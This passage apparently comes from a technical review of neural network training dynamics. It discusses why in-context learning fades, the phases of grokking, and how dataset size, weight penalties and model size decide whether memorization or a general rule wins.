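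In the simulations, the hybrid's error rose briefly just as ICL was nearly complete. When Singh and colleagues went back to the transformer's loss curves, they found a similar bump. This counts in the model's favour, because they had not designed the equations to produce it. However, the competition is an assumption. The model describes what happens if the first layer cannot serve both solutions, but does not explain why it cannot.

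### Removing the late solution's advantage

The case μ₁ = 0 suggested the experiment mentioned earlier, in which ICL persisted when the matching context image was identical to the query. Normally, the two images are different drawings of the same character, so ICL has to match two images that both vary, while the hybrid links the query to a label that never changes. Using identical images removed this disadvantage, and accuracy on the swapped-label test approached 100% in the two-layer network.

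A repeat of the experiment used the 12-layer design from 2023, with all three matching images in the context identical to the query. In-context learning (ICL) showed no sign of declining. This evidence is weaker because the larger network takes much longer to lose ICL, and even with ordinary data ICL had not fully faded by the end of the comparison.

The first layer faces the same competing demands in this experiment as before, so competition for that layer cannot be enough to remove ICL. The late solution must also have an advantage, as it must in the toy model. A decline is not always permanent, because ICL faded and later came back when Singh and colleagues added MLPs to the two-layer network and used only five drawings per character.

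### A decline without a rival

In Turnbull and Simon's account, early ICL is unfinished memorization, so nothing has to suppress it. The model first learns to use the average of the training relationships. It then learns a term that estimates the current relationship from the examples in the context, which brings the model close to the generalizing solution. More complex terms later pull this estimate towards the nearest training relationship. This makes predictions more accurate if the current relationship is in the training set and less accurate if it is new.

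Turnbull and Simon tracked these terms during training and found that error on new relationships was lowest once the context term had finished growing, then rose as the next term developed. Nothing had to suppress the context term, just as nothing removed the earlier modes in the salmon example.

They also tested the idea on 12-layer transformers. According to their theory, the complex terms depend on how far the set of training relationships departs from a normal distribution. They built several sets of 256 relationships that differed mainly in the fourth cumulant, one measure of this departure. When the fourth cumulant had a typical value, the transformer generalized at first and then memorized. At 30% of that value, memorization began later, and at zero, the transformer kept generalizing for the whole run.

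The result supports their view of what drives memorization in this task. The experiment measured only errors, so it does not show whether the transformer kept its early computation intact. In the handwritten-character network, the attention patterns behind ICL did disappear, so ICL may fade for different reasons in the two tasks.

### The cleanup phase of grokking

In grokking, the early solution fits the training data perfectly, so training errors cannot remove it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tracked its decline by measuring the memorizing and generalizing solutions separately. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of all addition problems modulo 113. The final network uses the sine-and-cosine algorithm described earlier, with only 5 of the 56 possible frequencies.

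This makes it possible to split the logits into two parts. The "restricted loss" keeps only the five frequencies and so measures how well the general rule works alone. The "excluded loss" removes those frequencies and measures how well the remainder, which is mostly memorization, fits the training data. The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
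|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorization | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Rises | Begins to fall | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The general rule formed well before the network began to do well on unseen sums. During that time, deleting everything except the rule's five frequencies would have improved the network's answers, so the remaining memorization was interfering with a rule that already worked. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay was removing the memorization.

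The excluded loss rose mainly during circuit formation, so by this measure the memorizing part had stopped fitting the training data on its own before cleanup began. What remained of it did little for the training sums but still disturbed the answers to new ones. Cleanup did not remove all of it, since deleting every frequency the general solution doesn't use still lowered the already tiny loss by 70% at the end of training.

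*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same phases when small networks learned other group operations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, still describes grokking as a process in which a network finishes learning a general rule and then loses its memorizing components.

When Nanda and colleagues trained the network without weight decay, it did not grok and the excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the general rule never formed. We therefore can't tell from this run whether memorization would survive alongside a complete rule if nothing penalized it. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all the runs at two of the three rates they tried, so the pressure against memorization does not have to come from a weight penalty. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights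 never produced grokking in their runs, although Notsawo and colleagues later obtained it with such a penalty on a similar task.

The timing of the penalty also matters. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) applied weight decay for only 5,000 of 20,000 training steps and measured accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. Decay during the first 5,000 steps had no effect, and accuracy stayed at chance (15%). Decay that began anywhere from step 2,500 to step 12,500 worked as well as decay throughout training, which gave 91%. When decay ran from step 2,500 to step 7,500, the network kept its general solution for the remaining 12,500 steps without it. In these experiments, weight decay was needed to bring about the switch but not to maintain it.

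Outgrowing the early solution may still play a part in some cases of grokking. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, networks grokked without weight decay while their weights grew. If the logits from the rule keep rising and those from memorization do not, accuracy on new sums will improve even if the network never removes what it memorized.

### Which weights bear the penalty

A weight penalty can either preserve ICL or make it fade, depending on which weights it applies to. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that L2 regularization kept ICL from fading, whereas Nguyen and Reddy, who penalized different weights, needed a penalty to make it fade.

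In the main 2023 experiments, the penalty covered nearly all of the network's weights. Strengthening it slowed the decline of ICL until no decline was visible within the run. Accuracy on the IWL test, which measures stored labels, now rose slightly and fell again. Singh and colleagues concluded that a general penalty favours ICL because it requires smaller weights than stored labels do. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, however, lost ICL only when the penalty was heavier on the attention weights than on the MLP, which stores the labels.

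The two-circuit example used earlier for circuit efficiency can include both cases. Let P_A and P_M be the weight norms that attention and the MLP need to produce the same logit, and let λ_A and λ_M be the penalties on them. If each part's output is proportional to its weights, the lowest total penalty for a given combined logit divides the strength in the ratio

ICL / stored labels = (λ_M P_M²) / (λ_A P_A²).

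Suppose stored labels need ten times more squared weight than ICL. Under equal penalties, ICL ends up ten times as strong as the stored labels. If the penalty on attention is 1,000 times heavier, ICL ends up only a hundredth as strong. In Nguyen and Reddy's simulation of the minimal model, the penalty on attention was 10 million times heavier. An MLP's output is not proportional to its weights, so these ratios of strength are only illustrative, but a heavier penalty on attention should still favor the stored labels.

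Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time, with results consistent with this explanation. ICL still faded when the decay applied only to the attention layers, but it faded less when the decay applied only to the MLPs or only to the image-processing network at the input. The Lambert W formula predicts the same pattern, because a penalty on the MLP limits how well it can memorize, which stops c₃ from falling. If c₃ cannot drop below 0.1 and λ is 0.001, w stays at about 3.4, and ICL survives.

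With very strong regularization (an L2 coefficient above 0.0001), ICL again faded in the 2023 experiments, but accuracy on stored labels never rose above zero. The penalty was apparently too strong for the network to keep either solution. The formula also gives a small w when λ is large, but it does not explain why ICL first appears and then fades under a constant penalty.

The location of the penalty does not explain the fading that occurs without any regularization. A conflict over shared components could explain it, but Singh and colleagues demonstrated that conflict only in their smaller 2025 network and did not trace the heads of the 12-layer one. Nguyen and Reddy add that the subcircuits in a real transformer are hard to penalize separately. For example, the attention layer's output may pass through the MLP, so a penalty on the MLP could slow both solutions.

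Neither group varied the penalties on the two solutions independently in one network. Doing so would show whether the outcome reverses at some ratio of the two penalties. The two-layer network of 2025 would be a harder test. It has no MLP, and both solutions use its attention layers, so it is unclear which one a penalty on attention as a whole would favor. Researchers would have to penalize the first layer's attention to the previous item separately from the weights that link characters to labels, and then see which solution survives.

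## How does the crossover depend on the training data?

The effect of more varied training data on the crossover time depends on whether the slow solution is memorization or a general rule. In transience, memorization is the slow solution, so extra variety postpones the crossover and may prevent it. In grokking, the general rule is the slow solution, so extra data usually bring the crossover forward, although in some tasks adding data beyond a certain point delays it.

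"More data" can mean an increase in any of several quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks (K) | Distinct items or processes that the network could memorize |
| Dataset size | Distinct training examples |
| Repetition | How many times training reuses the same example |
| Context length (N) | Items in a single input |

These quantities often change together. For example, a network that trains for a fixed number of steps sees each example fewer times if the dataset is larger. Experiments on transience mostly vary the number of tasks and generate new sequences at every step. Experiments on grokking usually vary the number of stored examples of a single rule.

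### Four ways to predict a Markov chain

Gibson and colleagues have studied the number of tasks in the most detail. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by Markov chains, which are random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of probabilities for moving from any state to any other. They drew K tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Every training sequence was a new sample from one of these chains, so the network could memorize the chains but not the sequences.

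Four solutions are possible:

| | From how often each state occurs | From which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Frequency rule: predict the states that are common in the sequence | Transition rule: predict the states that have followed the current one |
| Memorization | Identify the chain from its frequencies, then use its stored table | Identify the chain from its transitions, then use its stored table |

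The transition rule predicts the next state by counting earlier transitions. If the current state has occurred n times before and a given state followed it m times, the rule gives that state a probability of (m + 1)/(n + 10) of coming next. For example, if n is 20 and m is 9, the probability is 10/30, or one third. The rule works for any chain, including one the network has never seen.

Transition-based memorization makes better predictions for the training chains because it needs less evidence than the transition rule. The transition rule has to estimate a ten-state chain's 90 independent probabilities from the sequence, and a sequence of 256 states provides only two or three observations of each transition on average. Memorization has to identify the chain, which takes seven bits when there are 128 to choose from. With 128 chains, transition-based memorization came close to its lowest possible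 loss after about 100 states, while the transition rule needed about 10,000 to do comparably well.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, first mapped which of these solutions determines a network's output as training time and the number of training chains vary. They trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 chains and ran two tests throughout training. In one, they shuffled the input, which destroys information about transitions but leaves the frequencies unchanged. In the other, they checked whether predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains, a sign of memorization. The results divided the map into four regions, or phases.

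Gibson and colleagues found the same phases and estimated two thresholds in K:

| Number of chains | Order of solutions |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Frequency rule, frequency-based memorization, transition-based memorization |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Frequency rule, transition rule, transition-based memorization |
| Above about 7,000 | Frequency rule, then transition rule indefinitely |

Transience occurs only in the middle range, whose boundaries vary between experiments. In Park and colleagues' experiment, 64 chains were enough for the transition rule to appear, and memorization began to replace it after about 1,000 steps. They described the network's predictions at each checkpoint as a weighted average of the four solutions, and chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains. Using the same weights, they predicted how the error on new chains would fall and later rise.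 The training loss changed smoothly throughout.

The crossover depends on the complexity of each task as well as the number of tasks. When Park and colleagues reduced the chains from ten states to two, the transition rule almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two independent probabilities, so the network could easily memorize many chains.

To confirm that the late solution identifies a chain, Gibson and colleagues took the second attention layer's output for a sequence from one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted the next state using the first chain's table. In the memorizing phase, this layer's output therefore determines which stored table the rest of the network uses.

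### The formation time of the transition rule

The transition rule forms after about the same number of training steps for any K above the lower threshold. K affects the outcome by changing how long memorization takes, as in Nguyen and Reddy's task, where memorization time grew roughly as K^0.7.

Context length affects the formation time, at least in simplified networks. Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a model whose early training depends mainly on two numbers, δ and β. One, δ, sets how strongly the first attention layer attends to the previous state. The other, β, sets how strongly the second layer favours positions where the first layer has recorded the current state. When both are large, the second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads which state came next.

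Both numbers start at zero, so each layer averages over the states it can see. β still receives a weak training signal. Suppose state B often follows state A. Positions that hold B then tend to have an A just before them, and at position i that A makes up 1/i of the first layer's average. The average therefore gives A slightly more weight at positions that hold B than elsewhere. If the current state is A, increasing β moves attention towards those positions, which improves the prediction.

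Adding these contributions over N positions gives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is close to ln N + 0.58. The second layer gives each position a share of 1/N, so β grows at a rate proportional to (log N)/N. The rule appears suddenly once β is of order 1, which makes the formation time

t ∝ N / log N.

A context of 1,024 states should therefore take about 3.2 times as long as one of 256. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, where the formation time is proportional to N, it would take four times as long.

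The other number, δ, also gets a small initial push, because a randomly drawn chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to a state two steps after leaving it. Gibson and colleagues removed this tendency from the data by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence. As they predicted, δ then grew in proportion to t² instead of t. The network normally uses weak correlations to learn the transition rule, even though they have little to do with how the finished rule works. Similarly, in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment with label counts, removing random variation made ICL fail more often.

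The N/log N law held for networks that predict only the state after a context of fixed length, use plain stochastic gradient descent, and represent position by adding a learned bias to the attention scores. If the network instead predicts the next state at every position, the time should grow as N/(log N)², and the measured trend was consistent with this. With AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, the time was then roughly constant, because rescaling cancels the effect of a weaker signal. The law failed with rotary encoding, which represents position by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

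The transformer used to map the phases predicts at every position, is trained with AdamW and uses rotary encoding. The N/log N law therefore explains how a transition rule can form in a simple network, but does not predict how the 94-chain threshold would change with longer sequences.

Longer contexts also make memorization less valuable, because the transition rule's estimates improve as the network sees more of a sequence, and a stored table then adds less. This should weaken the pressure to switch, but the longer formation time must be weighed against it, since that gives memorization a head start.

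### A threshold set by speed

Near the lower threshold, small differences between runs determine whether the transition rule forms. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different random starting weights. The rule formed early in some networks and had not formed after 50,000 steps in others, with few in between. Nguyen and Reddy saw the same split near their own threshold, and a kinetic competition would explain the split here too.

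Each of the two interventions described earlier tested this explanation by changing how fast the network learned one of the solutions. The researchers slowed learning of the transition rule by multiplying the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state by 0.1, and trained for ten times as many steps to compensate. This roughly doubled the threshold. They sped up memorization by giving the network's second MLP a code for the chain that had produced each sequence, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

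They also checked that each change mainly affected its intended target. The weaker gradient delayed the transition rule but not memorization. The code sped up memorization when there were few chains, but did not change how the transition rule formed when there were many.

A network that receives the chain's identity no longer has to infer it from the sequence, so memorization can form faster and also reach a lower loss. The tenfold shift may reflect both effects. Cutting the gradient doesn't change the lowest loss each solution can reach, so the doubling is more direct evidence that speed matters.

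The number of chains, K, affects accuracy as well as speed. Frequency-based memorization, the competing solution at this threshold, becomes less accurate as K grows because more chains have similar frequencies. With enough chains, its loss is higher than the transition rule's even if the network has memorized every table perfectly.

### The wait for memorization

Above the lower threshold, the transition rule forms first and memorization can still replace it later. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the rule's sudden appearance until the training loss fell below the lowest loss the rule can reach. A network can only get below that loss by using stored information about the training chains.

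The wait grew faster and faster as K increased. Its main term followed

wait ∝ (K₂ − K)^(−2),

where K₂, the upper threshold, is about 7,000. The fitted curve also contained a linear offset. Leaving that out, the formula gives the following waits relative to the one for 1,000 chains:

| Number of chains | K₂ − K | Relative wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 5,000 | 1.44 |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
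| 6,000 | 1,000 | 36 |
| 6,500 | 500 | 144 |

Doubling the number of chains from 1,000 to 2,000 lengthens the wait by less than half, while going from 6,000 to 6,500 quadruples it. If the wait instead followed a law like K^0.7, it would grow steadily and never become infinite.

The ratios depend heavily on the estimate of K₂. Gibson and colleagues made a second estimate by counting how many chains a network had memorized. They counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was more than 0.001 below the transition rule's loss, because networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains showed chance differences of about that size. Beyond roughly 256 chains, the networks memorized only some of them, and the memorized share fell steadily as K increased. Extrapolating this decline suggests that the share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. If K₂ were 5,000 instead of 7,000, the wait for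 4,000 chains would be 16 times the wait for 1,000, instead of 4 times.

These counts also show that a network does not switch on all chains at once, so it may answer from memory on some while still using the transition rule on others. A crossover time based on the average loss can hide this difference. It would do the same for Bryan Chan and colleagues' networks, which used stored labels for common classes and the context for rare ones.

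The researchers attribute the upper threshold to limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into predictions. A simplified version of the memorizing subcircuit also stopped outperforming the transition rule when K became large enough. But the evidence is less direct than for the lower threshold, because the training loss keeps falling slowly when there are many chains. A run that has not memorized by its last step may lack the capacity or may only need more training.

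If both thresholds are real, two explanations of why varied data favour a general rule can both be right. Near 94 chains, the network has the capacity to memorize but learns the rule first, while near 7,000 it may lack the capacity to memorize well enough, however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues point to a similar pair of effects in diffusion models, a type of image generator, where the training time before memorization starts grows roughly in proportion to the dataset's size, and memorization disappears beyond a size that depends on the model.

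### Dataset size and the grokking delay

Grokking experiments usually involve only one rule, and researchers vary how many examples of it the network can train on. Power and colleagues measured the effect most closely on a table of permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and performing two in a row gives another permutation. There are 120 permutations, so the table of all ordered pairs has 14,400 entries.

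When the training set contained about 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to 99% accuracy on unseen entries by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five percentage points would multiply the time by 5.4 to 7.6. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and generally fell slightly as the set shrank, so nearly all of the extra delay came from slower generalization. Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential pattern on every task where they could get the network to generalize.

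The effect also occurs outside tables of operations. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports that the time to generalize rises rapidly near a critical dataset size when networks classify images of handwritten digits. In that study, unusually large starting weights could produce grokking when the network was trained on about 1,000 images, but not when it was trained on the full dataset.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* found a weaker dependence on the amount of training data in a broader set of runs. It varied the training fraction, network width, learning rate and weight decay of small networks without attention that learned modular addition or division. Across the 297 runs that generalized, the time to 95% test accuracy was proportional to D^(−2.04), where D is the fraction of the table in the training set, so doubling the data made generalization about four times faster. By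 this formula, reducing the fraction from 28% to 27% would increase the time by 8%, compared with the 40–50% that Power and colleagues found.

The two results may be compatible. The broader study used only four fractions, 30%, 50%, 70% and 97%, so most of its data came from outside the steep region. The fit also leaves out 59 runs that had not generalized after 150,000 steps, which would make the curve look flatter if such runs are more common at small fractions. A single power law is a reasonable summary of the range from 30% to 97%, but it is probably inaccurate near the smallest workable dataset.

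### Attempts to derive the delay

A purely exponential curve gives a finite time to generalize at every dataset size. If the network never generalizes below some minimum size, that time must rise faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks toward the minimum. The 2023 circuit-efficiency account of Varma and colleagues implies such a critical dataset size, but it compares final solutions and gives no formula for the delay, so it doesn't explain the shape of the curve. Simpler models offer several possible explanations, some of which predate that account.

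*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) derives the grokking time from how a network arranges its internal representations of numbers. When two sums in the training set have the same answer, such as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, they constrain the relative positions of the four numbers. More training examples supply more of these constraints, which determine the rate at which the representations settle into the right arrangement. The grokking time is inversely proportional to that rate.

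With less than about 40% of the data, the rate was usually zero because the constraints left part of the arrangement undetermined. Above that fraction, the rate increased on average with the amount of data. The predicted times and those of trained networks both fell as the dataset grew, but they agreed only qualitatively.

A linear model gives a more explicit divergence. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023), the delay depends mainly on r, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. For inputs with independent, normally distributed entries, the direction that the training data cover worst is learned at a rate proportional to (1 − √r)² when the dataset is large. The time needed to learn it is therefore proportional to

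1/(1 − √r)²,

which becomes infinite when there are only as many examples as dimensions. Going from two examples per dimension to 1.11 makes the time about 33 times longer. Going from 1.11 to 1.05 makes it another four times longer.

The delay arises because errors along directions that the training data covers poorly add little to the training error but count fully towards the test error. The model can fit its training examples almost perfectly while parts of the rule are still wrong. This happens without a separate memorizing subcircuit that must fade, so a steep rise in the delay near a critical dataset size is not in itself evidence of a race between two solutions.

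*Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) describes an even simpler case, in which training moves a single boundary between two classes. The boundary first passes the nearest training example, which brings the training error to zero, and later passes the edge of the class, which brings the test error to zero. With a perfectly balanced sample and no weight penalty, the delay is

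ln((ε + x)/ε),

where ε measures the separation between the classes and x is the distance from the edge of the class to the nearest training example. For ε = 0.1, reducing x from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the delay from 0.69 to about 0.1 units of time. A larger dataset usually has an example closer to the edge, so the expected delay is shorter.

*Predator-Prey Model* (2025) attributes an exponential curve to a random search, in which the network moves among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalizes. Under the Eyring formula from chemistry, which gives the rate of a reaction that has to cross an energy barrier, the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. If each additional example lowered the barrier by the same amount, the time would fall exponentially with dataset size. The paper's experiments produced such a curve with one training method but showed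 no clear dependence on dataset size with another.

These models differ in the shape of the curve they predict as well as in its cause. The linear model predicts a power-law divergence at a definite dataset size, while the random-walk explanation predicts an exponential with no divergence. Measurements very close to the smallest workable dataset could distinguish between them, but such runs take the longest and often end before the network generalizes. None of the models predicts the 40–50% increase that Power and colleagues measured in transformers.

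### When more data slow the rule down

Once there are enough examples to learn a rule, adding more can make learning it slower. Lee and No (2026) found this in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* using Needleman–Wunsch alignment, a task from genetics that scores how well two strings of letters match. The network receives two five-letter strings and must produce a 6 × 6 table of scores. Each entry inside the table is the largest of three values calculated from neighbouring entries. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

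So and colleagues trained small transformers on between 200 and 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of strings. They recorded how many weight updates each network needed to reach various accuracies on unseen pairs, up to 98%. Networks trained on intermediate-sized datasets needed the fewest updates. With larger datasets, accuracy on the training pairs and on unseen pairs rose at nearly the same time, so there was no longer a grokking delay, but both rose later. The same pattern appeared with different network depths and batch sizes.

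Whether more training data slows networks down depends on the task. For networks that multiplied three-digit numbers directly, adding data sped up generalization at first and then made little difference. Larger datasets slowed down networks that multiplied four-digit numbers and had to write out the intermediate products.

Near the smallest dataset that allowed some generalization, adding examples could reduce the number of updates needed to fit the training set. This may be because the network had partly learned a rule that gave the right answer for some training examples, which left fewer to memorize. If it had memorized each example separately, we would expect more examples to require more updates.

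To test this, So and colleagues added four random binary digits to the end of each correct answer. The digits stayed fixed during training but followed no rule, so the network could only memorize them. With small datasets, accuracy on the training tables and on the random digits rose together, while accuracy on unseen tables stayed low. With larger datasets, the network learned to produce the 36-entry tables before it memorized the four digits.

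Early in the transition, accuracy on unseen tables was roughly equal to accuracy on the training tables minus accuracy on the random digits. For example, a network that got 50% of the training tables and 30% of the digit strings right would get about 20% of the unseen tables right. This suggests that memorization and the rule contribute to training accuracy at the same time, and that the network can start learning the rule before it finishes memorizing. The difference is only a rough guide to how much each contributes, because the match held only at the beginning and memorizing digits is not necessarily as hard as memorizing tables.

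Memorizing the digits also took longer as the dataset grew. Some of the slowdown on the original task may have a similar cause, if the network has to memorize the details that its unfinished rule gets wrong. But this would not explain why direct multiplication shows no slowdown.

### Accidental clues in small datasets

To find out why tasks differ, So and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The network received a row of 20 cells and had to produce the next eight rows. All the rules had the same input and output format and the same training settings.

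| Rule | When the new cell is 1 | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | In five of the eight possible cases | Faster at first, then little change |
| 90 | Exactly one of the two neighbours is 1 | Shorter grokking delay at first, then slower learning |
| 150 | An odd number of the three cells are 1 | Little generalization within the training budget |

The rules differ in how much a network can predict before it has learned the complete rule. Under Rule 110, always guessing 1 is right 62.5% of the time if the input cells are random, and knowing one of the three cells improves the guess further. Under Rule 90, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and one neighbour alone gives no information about it, so the network must combine both neighbours to do better than chance. Under Rule 150, it must combine all three cells.

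However, a finite sample never has exactly even frequencies. In a small Rule 90 dataset, one output value will be slightly more common than the other by chance, and some neighbours will appear to predict the output on their own. These accidental clues can help the network begin to lower its training loss. They become weaker as the dataset grows, because the typical error in an observed frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. For a cell that should be 1 half the time, the typical deviation is about 5 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.5 points with 10,000.

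So and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones, which contain stronger clues. In a row with 14 ones, if a cell's left neighbour is 1, the right neighbour is 0 with probability 6/19, so the cell's next value is 1 32% of the time. If the left neighbour is 0, the next value is 1 with probability 14/19, or 74%. A single neighbour therefore helps predict the next value, although the rule is unchanged. At larger dataset sizes, these networks needed far fewer updates to reach 98% accuracy on ordinary random rows than networks trained on ordinary random rows did.

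The researchers also removed some of the accidental clues. They compared two datasets of 2,000 examples with the same target rows in the same proportions. In one, they chose the starting rows so that no single cell gave any information about the first update. Networks took longer on average to fit this balanced dataset. Dataset size and repetition were the same in both, so neither can explain the difference.

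Both experiments support the idea that small irregularities help networks get started, but each also changed other properties of the inputs. For instance, the balanced dataset affected how similar the starting rows were to one another. The comparison also measured how fast networks fitted the training data, not how fast they generalized. The explanation is better supported for Rule 90 than for the alignment task, where So and colleagues first saw the slowdown, because they did not measure comparable clues in that task.

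The slowdown also depends on measuring training time in updates. Each update in the alignment task used 160 examples, so 10,000 updates amount to 320 passes through a dataset of 5,000 examples but only 16 passes through one of 100,000. Networks with larger datasets still generalized after fewer passes. An intermediate dataset size may therefore be best for minimizing the computation a network needs to learn a rule, but not for minimizing how often it must see each example.

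## How does model size shift the race?

Larger networks usually take less time both to memorize their training data and to learn a general rule, but the two times shrink by different factors. Size can therefore change which solution comes first, even on the same data. In transformers that learn modular division, small networks learn the rule without a delay, while larger ones fit the training data first and generalize later. The effect of size is much less clear in transience, where memorization is the slow solution.

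### Timing the two solutions separately

A network training on modular division may memorize some answers while it learns the rule, so its accuracy curves do not show how long memorization alone would take. Song and Ye therefore timed memorization in separate runs on random data. The memorization time, T_mem, is the number of epochs a network takes to get 99% of its random training labels right. The generalization time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network training on half of a division table takes to get 99% of the other half right.

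Song and Ye used two-layer transformers of different widths. The width d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each symbol inside the network. For division modulo p, a network of width d has 32d² + (2p + 9)d parameters, or adjustable weights. For each width and each of the ten primes p from 97 to 139, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights for up to 5,000 epochs.

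The random labels had to contain as much information as the division answers. Specifying one of V equally likely symbols takes log₂V bits, and the vocabulary has p + 2 symbols (the numbers, the division sign and the equals sign). For p = 113, each answer takes 6.85 bits. The training half of the table has 6,328 equations, so memorizing it takes about 43,300 bits. The two datasets may still differ in difficulty at the same number of bits, because the inputs in the random set are also random, whereas division equations all have the same form.

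### Capacity in bits per parameter

To estimate how many bits a network can store, Song and Ye adapted a method from *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). If a trained network gives the right label a probability q, that label counts as

log₂V + log₂q

stored bits. With 115 symbols, a network that guesses has q = 1/115 and has stored nothing. At q = 1/2 it has stored 5.85 bits, and at q = 1 all 6.85. The method adds this up over a random dataset and repeats the measurement with datasets of different sizes. The largest total is the estimate of capacity.

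Across six networks of different widths, capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the training answers for p = 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the six networks had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters each.

Song and Ye found that networks well above about 55,000 parameters, the estimated size at which grokking's delay would appear if capacity alone determined it, still generalized without a delay. They concluded that such networks have room to memorize the answers but learn the rule sooner. Nguyen and Reddy proposed the same kinetic competition for in-context learning (ICL).

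The evidence that these networks could memorize is less clear than the capacity estimate suggests. In a longer test with p = 113, Song and Ye trained two networks of about 99,000 parameters on the random labels for 30,000 epochs. Neither reached 99% accuracy, although their estimated capacity was nearly twice what the labels required. We can't tell from such runs whether a network would eventually memorize the labels with more training.

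### The fitted laws

The capacity fraction f is the share of a network's estimated capacity that the dataset would fill:

f = (bits in the dataset) / (0.785 × P),

where P is the number of parameters. Memorization times for datasets of different sizes fell roughly on a single curve when Song and Ye plotted them against f. They fitted the two times with

T_mem = B·e^(γf)

T_gen = A·p^a·P^(−b)

and obtained B ≈ 2.94, γ ≈ 15.5, A ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸, a ≈ −0.452 and b ≈ 1.11. The value 0.785 only sets the unit in which f is measured. If the true capacity per parameter were twice as large, f would halve, the fitted γ would double, and the predicted times would not change.

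Doubling the number of parameters divides the generalization time by about 2.2 at any size. Its effect on memorization depends on how full the network is, because doubling P halves the exponent γf. For p = 113, the laws give the following times:

| Parameters | Capacity fraction f | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 0.37 | 870 | 170 |
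| 200,000 | 0.28 | 210 | 125 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.18 | 51 | 79 |

A network with 100,000 parameters should therefore learn the rule long before it memorizes the answers, while one with 300,000 should memorize first. The first prediction is much safer than the second. Two networks with about 114,000 parameters took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorize the random labels, roughly twice as long as the law gives, so the real gap at small sizes is even wider. The law underestimates these times partly because Song and Ye left out runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs, which were more than half of the memorization runs in the range they fitted.

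At 300,000 parameters, whether memorization or generalization is faster depends on which fit is used. This size lies just outside the range that Song and Ye used for the two laws. They also fitted memorization times over a wider range and obtained 12.07·e^(11.1f), which gives 93 epochs instead of 51 and would make memorization slower than generalization. The wider fit is probably better for large networks, because two networks with 1.5 million parameters memorized the labels in 17 epochs on average, compared with 18 under the wider fit and 5 under the narrower one.

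### Why memorization might depend on capacity so strongly

Song and Ye suggest that stored examples interfere with one another. An update that helps the network learn one label can damage others that share its weights, and repairing the damage undoes part of the update. In their simplified model, each of n stored examples removes the part of an update that lies along c of the P directions in which the weights can move. If the directions are random and independent, the average share of the update's squared length that survives is

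(1 − c/P)^n ≈ e^(−nc/P).

If progress is proportional to the share of an update that survives, memorization time grows as e^(nc/P). The exponent depends on the amount of stored data per parameter, as in the fitted law. For p = 113, Song and Ye set c to 114, the number of wrong symbols that the right one must outscore. About 0.07% of an update then survives in a network of 100,000 parameters, and 9% in one of 300,000.

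This choice of c gives values of γ between 11.6 and 15.4 across the ten primes, similar to the fitted values. However, Song and Ye made the comparison after seeing the data and did not measure how many directions an example constrains. The exponent also depends on how the network trains. In a separate analysis, γ fell from 17.6 to 7.2 when every update used the whole dataset instead of batches of 512 examples.

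Song and Ye's law implies that a network of fixed size needs more passes over a larger dataset, because the dataset takes up more of the network's capacity. Nguyen and Reddy instead found that their networks needed fewer exposures to each item as the number of items grew. Neither result is a general law of memorization. The two groups trained different networks with different settings, and Nguyen and Reddy's networks may have been further from capacity.

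The generalization law has no comparable explanation. Song and Ye could not derive how it depends on network size or on the prime, but they found that generalization time was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so ten times more decay made it about three times shorter.

### Where grokking begins

Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest network size at which all ten runs have a delay. For each prime, they compared this onset with a predicted size, where the measured memorization and generalization times cross. The observed and predicted sizes ranked the ten primes in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.988), but the observed onset was typically about 32% below the prediction.

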